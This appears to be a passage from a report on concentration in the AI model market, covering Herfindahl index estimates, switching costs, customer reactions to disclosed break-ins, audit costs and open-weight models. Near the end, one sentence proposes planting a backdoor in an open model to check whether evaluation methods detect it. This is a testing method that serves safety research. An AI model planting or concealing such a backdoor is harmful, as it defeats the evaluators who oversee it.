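Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, while the previous guidelines set the threshold at 2,500.

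Much of the data on business use comes from firms that have invested in the developers. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent (figures reproduced in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 2026). The squares of these three shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12 per cent of spending adds at most 144. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the investment firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56 per cent of spending. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers, who expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each.

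Each investor's survey thus put its own company first. That may be a coincidence, since the surveys had different respondents, but it is a reason to be wary of either ranking. The survey results are much closer on market concentration.

The main source of data on consumer use is the web-traffic company Similarweb. A Russian news report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), gives shares of website and app visits that the marketing agency Graphite calculated from Similarweb's data. El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for browser visits only. A paper on supply chains, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many developers' models through one connection.

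| Measure | Source | Largest shares, % | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending, 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | About 2,800 | 3.6 |
| Business spending expected for 2026 | eMarketer, on a16z's survey | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | About 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Website and app visits, July–September 2026 | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* | ChatGPT 81.4, Claude 6.8, Gemini 5 | About 6,700 | 1.5 |
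| Browser visits, September 2026 | El Destape | ChatGPT 56.4, Gemini 25, Claude 9.6 | About 3,900 | 2.6 |
| Use through OpenRouter | *Artificial Intelligence* | Largest 19, all others below 16 | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The market is highly concentrated on every measure except OpenRouter usage, where users can change models with very little effort. These users also chose the service because they wanted variety, so easy switching may explain only part of the difference. Even on OpenRouter, concentration varies with the task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that a few commercial providers dominate programming, translation, and legal and health-related work there.

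Concentration in language-model services has fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The paper calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, which would be correct under the old guidelines but is not under those of 2023.

### A lead that lasts seven weeks

Technical leadership shifts between developers much faster than sales do. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A customer who is unhappy with one developer's model can usually find another developer's that is nearly as good or better. If customers stay anyway, a lack of capable rivals is probably not the main reason.

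One reason is that switching is difficult. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a customer may leave behind, including chat histories, tools set up for one developer's models, and prompts and tests tuned to how those models behave. It cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy, which suggests that customers pay a lot for reliability and integration, and to avoid switching. They may also be paying partly for a familiar name they trust.

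Frequent changes in which model leads can discourage switching. If a better model would be worth $100,000 a year to a firm and switching would cost $50,000, the move pays if the lead lasts a year, but the firm gains only about $13,000 if another model overtakes it after seven weeks. A lasting difference in safety would justify the cost more easily, but the firm would have to be able to see it.

The evidence on whether firms switch developers is mixed. Ramp, a corporate card provider that tracks what its customers buy, describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding models as minimal in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Yet *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites Menlo's finding that only 11 per cent of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The paper concludes that businesses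 seldom replace a developer and more often add one.

Cloud contracts also make customers less likely to switch suppliers. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 per cent of their market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. A business that has negotiated terms and security checks with one of them can add a model from its catalogue much more easily than sign up a new supplier. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses a stronger form of this power called vertical foreclosure, in which a company that controls something its competitors need shuts them out or gives them worse terms. But the paper also cites figures in which Microsoft's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 per cent, even though it sells both cloud services and office software. Microsoft has built one of its Copilot products on Anthropic's models.

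For consumers, the default option may matter more than any contract. Meta AI grew from 384 million monthly users in September 2024 to 1.2 billion in March 2026 entirely through Meta's existing apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026). That spring, more Americans distrusted Meta AI than any of the other five brands compared earlier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) attributes part of Gemini's growth to Google's ability to send people to it from Android and Search. A large user share is therefore poor evidence that people trust a product, let alone that it is safe.

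### What customers did after the break-ins

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 offer an early test of whether customers leave over safety. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 43.8 per cent of the American businesses it tracks paid Anthropic in August and 39.8 per cent paid OpenAI, both slightly more than in July. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the figures had risen to 44.8 and 40.6 per cent by October. ChatGPT's visits grew by almost 20 per cent to a record in September.

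These figures show no mass departure of customers, but some could have left without it showing. Ramp counts any business that pays anything as a customer, so the count would not fall if a business halved its spending or if new customers replaced those who left. The heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by 9.7 per cent in August. Ramp suggested holidays, price cuts and a shift to cheaper models as reasons, and by October these firms were spending more than before. Nobody knows how fast either developer would have grown without the break-ins.

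Customers had several reasons to stay. The break-ins hurt other organisations and happened during tests, and a business wanting to leave OpenAI would probably have looked first at Anthropic, which had the same problem. Whatever the reason, *φ* seems to be very low for failures of this kind.

Customers switch when they see a better product. Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, found that some businesses moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50 to 27 per cent in two years, according to Menlo. In the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than named price or performance. These organisations may have been thinking more about protecting their own data than about preventing harm to others.

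More competition may therefore strengthen the incentive to put performance ahead of safety. If 80 per cent of customers would leave over weak coding but only 5 per cent over a break-in at another company, a developer facing strong rivals has good reason to move staff from safety to coding. Trout lists a race for market share among the pressures that push AI developers toward unbalanced research spending. In the summer, SpaceXAI (xAI in the safety rankings) got a failing grade in the AI Safety Index. Yet in October the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, the fastest growth of any developer that Kharazian discusses.

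Leaving a developer also seems to be getting easier. In February 2026, 16 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Kharazian (2026). In October only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both companies. At least about 70 per cent of OpenAI's customers in the sample therefore already had an account with its main rival. But The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) cautions that Ramp's customers are mostly American and don't represent businesses in general.

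A few large buyers also matter far more than the rest. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp. If a serious failure drove away half of these big spenders but only a tenth of the others, a developer with this distribution of revenue would lose about a tenth of its customers but 42 per cent of its revenue. Most of the big spenders are technology and finance companies, which can afford to commission tests or demand audit reports. If they made safety a condition of their contracts, they could discipline a developer even if most of its customers ignored safety.

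### What a handful of developers means for testing

Concentration lets evaluators cover most of the market by testing a few companies. By Menlo's figures, testing three companies would cover 88 per cent of business spending on models. If the market looked like OpenRouter, the three largest companies would account for at most about half of use, and evaluators would have to divide their effort among more companies to achieve the same coverage.

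Market concentration also gives each developer more power over its evaluators. An evaluator that offends one of three leading developers could lose access to a third of the systems most worth testing, compared with a tenth if there were ten developers. Even a well-funded evaluator therefore has more reason to be tactful in a concentrated market.

When there are fewer developers, evaluators also have fewer companies to compare. An evaluator who has seen only two companies' procedures for handling incidents can't easily tell whether a weakness they share is unavoidable or results from carelessness. And if a test misses a flaw in a leading model, the flaw reaches a large part of the market at once.

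### New developers and the cost of a certificate

As the earlier examples showed, an unknown developer has the most to gain from a credible test, because a pass could win it a contract it would not otherwise get. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to healthcare, finance and food, where certificates give buyers a simple signal about qualities they can't check for themselves.

But newcomers may find it hardest to pay for an audit. An audit at AAL-2, the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, costs $1 million or more. For a company that earns $10 million a year, $1 million is 10 per cent of revenue, while for one that earns $20 billion it is 0.005 per cent. A law that made such an audit compulsory for everyone could protect the established developers from competition, and they might even welcome a more expensive standard than safety requires.

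The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by requiring audits only from large developers. But a small developer would then have no audit to show a cautious customer unless it chose to pay for one. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could pay for a promising newcomer's first audit. Alternatively, a newcomer could start with a cheap test of the risks that matter for its product and face deeper checks as its models became more capable.

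Certified newcomers could also make established developers more careful by giving their customers an alternative. Suppose that their arrival cuts a leading developer's margin from 2 to 1.5 but raises *φ* from 0.2 to 0.5. Then *φ·m* rises from 0.4 to 0.75, and the leader's incentive to stay honest almost doubles. This works only if the certificate is strict, because customers who switch to a newcomer with an easily earned certificate may end up with a more dangerous product.

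### Models that anyone can test

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give customers another way to rely less on developers' reputations. Anyone with suitable computers can examine such a model, train it further or attack its safeguards without the developer's permission, and evaluators can publish their findings without anyone's approval. A user can also compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm she has the exact version an evaluator tested, which no customer of a closed model can do.

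In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter supporting open models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the letter's argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to people who don't have their own.

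Anthropic, which sells closed models, published a reply three days later. The company warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States, but said it had never called for a ban on open weights. The argument about misuse is strong because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model or add a filter, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Users can also train away the safeguards. Outside tests of an open model may therefore reveal a danger only after it is too late to contain it.

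Anyone can run an open model and sell access to it, so its developer probably earns a smaller margin than a closed developer and has less to lose from a scandal. But outsiders are far more likely to find a flaw in an open model. With made-up but plausible numbers, an open developer with *m* at 0.1, *d* at 0.8 and *φ* at 0.8 would pass up a saving of about 0.58, while a closed one with *m* at 2, *d* at 0.05 and *φ* at 0.2 would pass up only 0.18. This advantage applies only to flaws in the model itself, because public weights don't reveal how the developer treats whistleblowers or what it is training next.

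Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A company that wants to summarise documents can realistically use an open model instead, and that option limits how badly a closed developer can treat its customers. But four months can be a long time for a regulator worried about the newest dangerous abilities, and tests of open models can't show what the leading closed ones can do. Researchers can still check a testing method on open models before applying it to closed ones, for instance by hiding a backdoor in an open model and seeing whether the test finds it.

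Few businesses so far use open models as an alternative. Ramp found that 6.4 per cent of businesses that spend money on AI use them. The true figure is probably lower, because Ramp counts everyone who uses a routing platform, and those platforms also offer closed models. Most businesses would also need another company to run an open model for them. That company could change the settings or keep their data, so they would have to rely on its reputation instead of the developer's.
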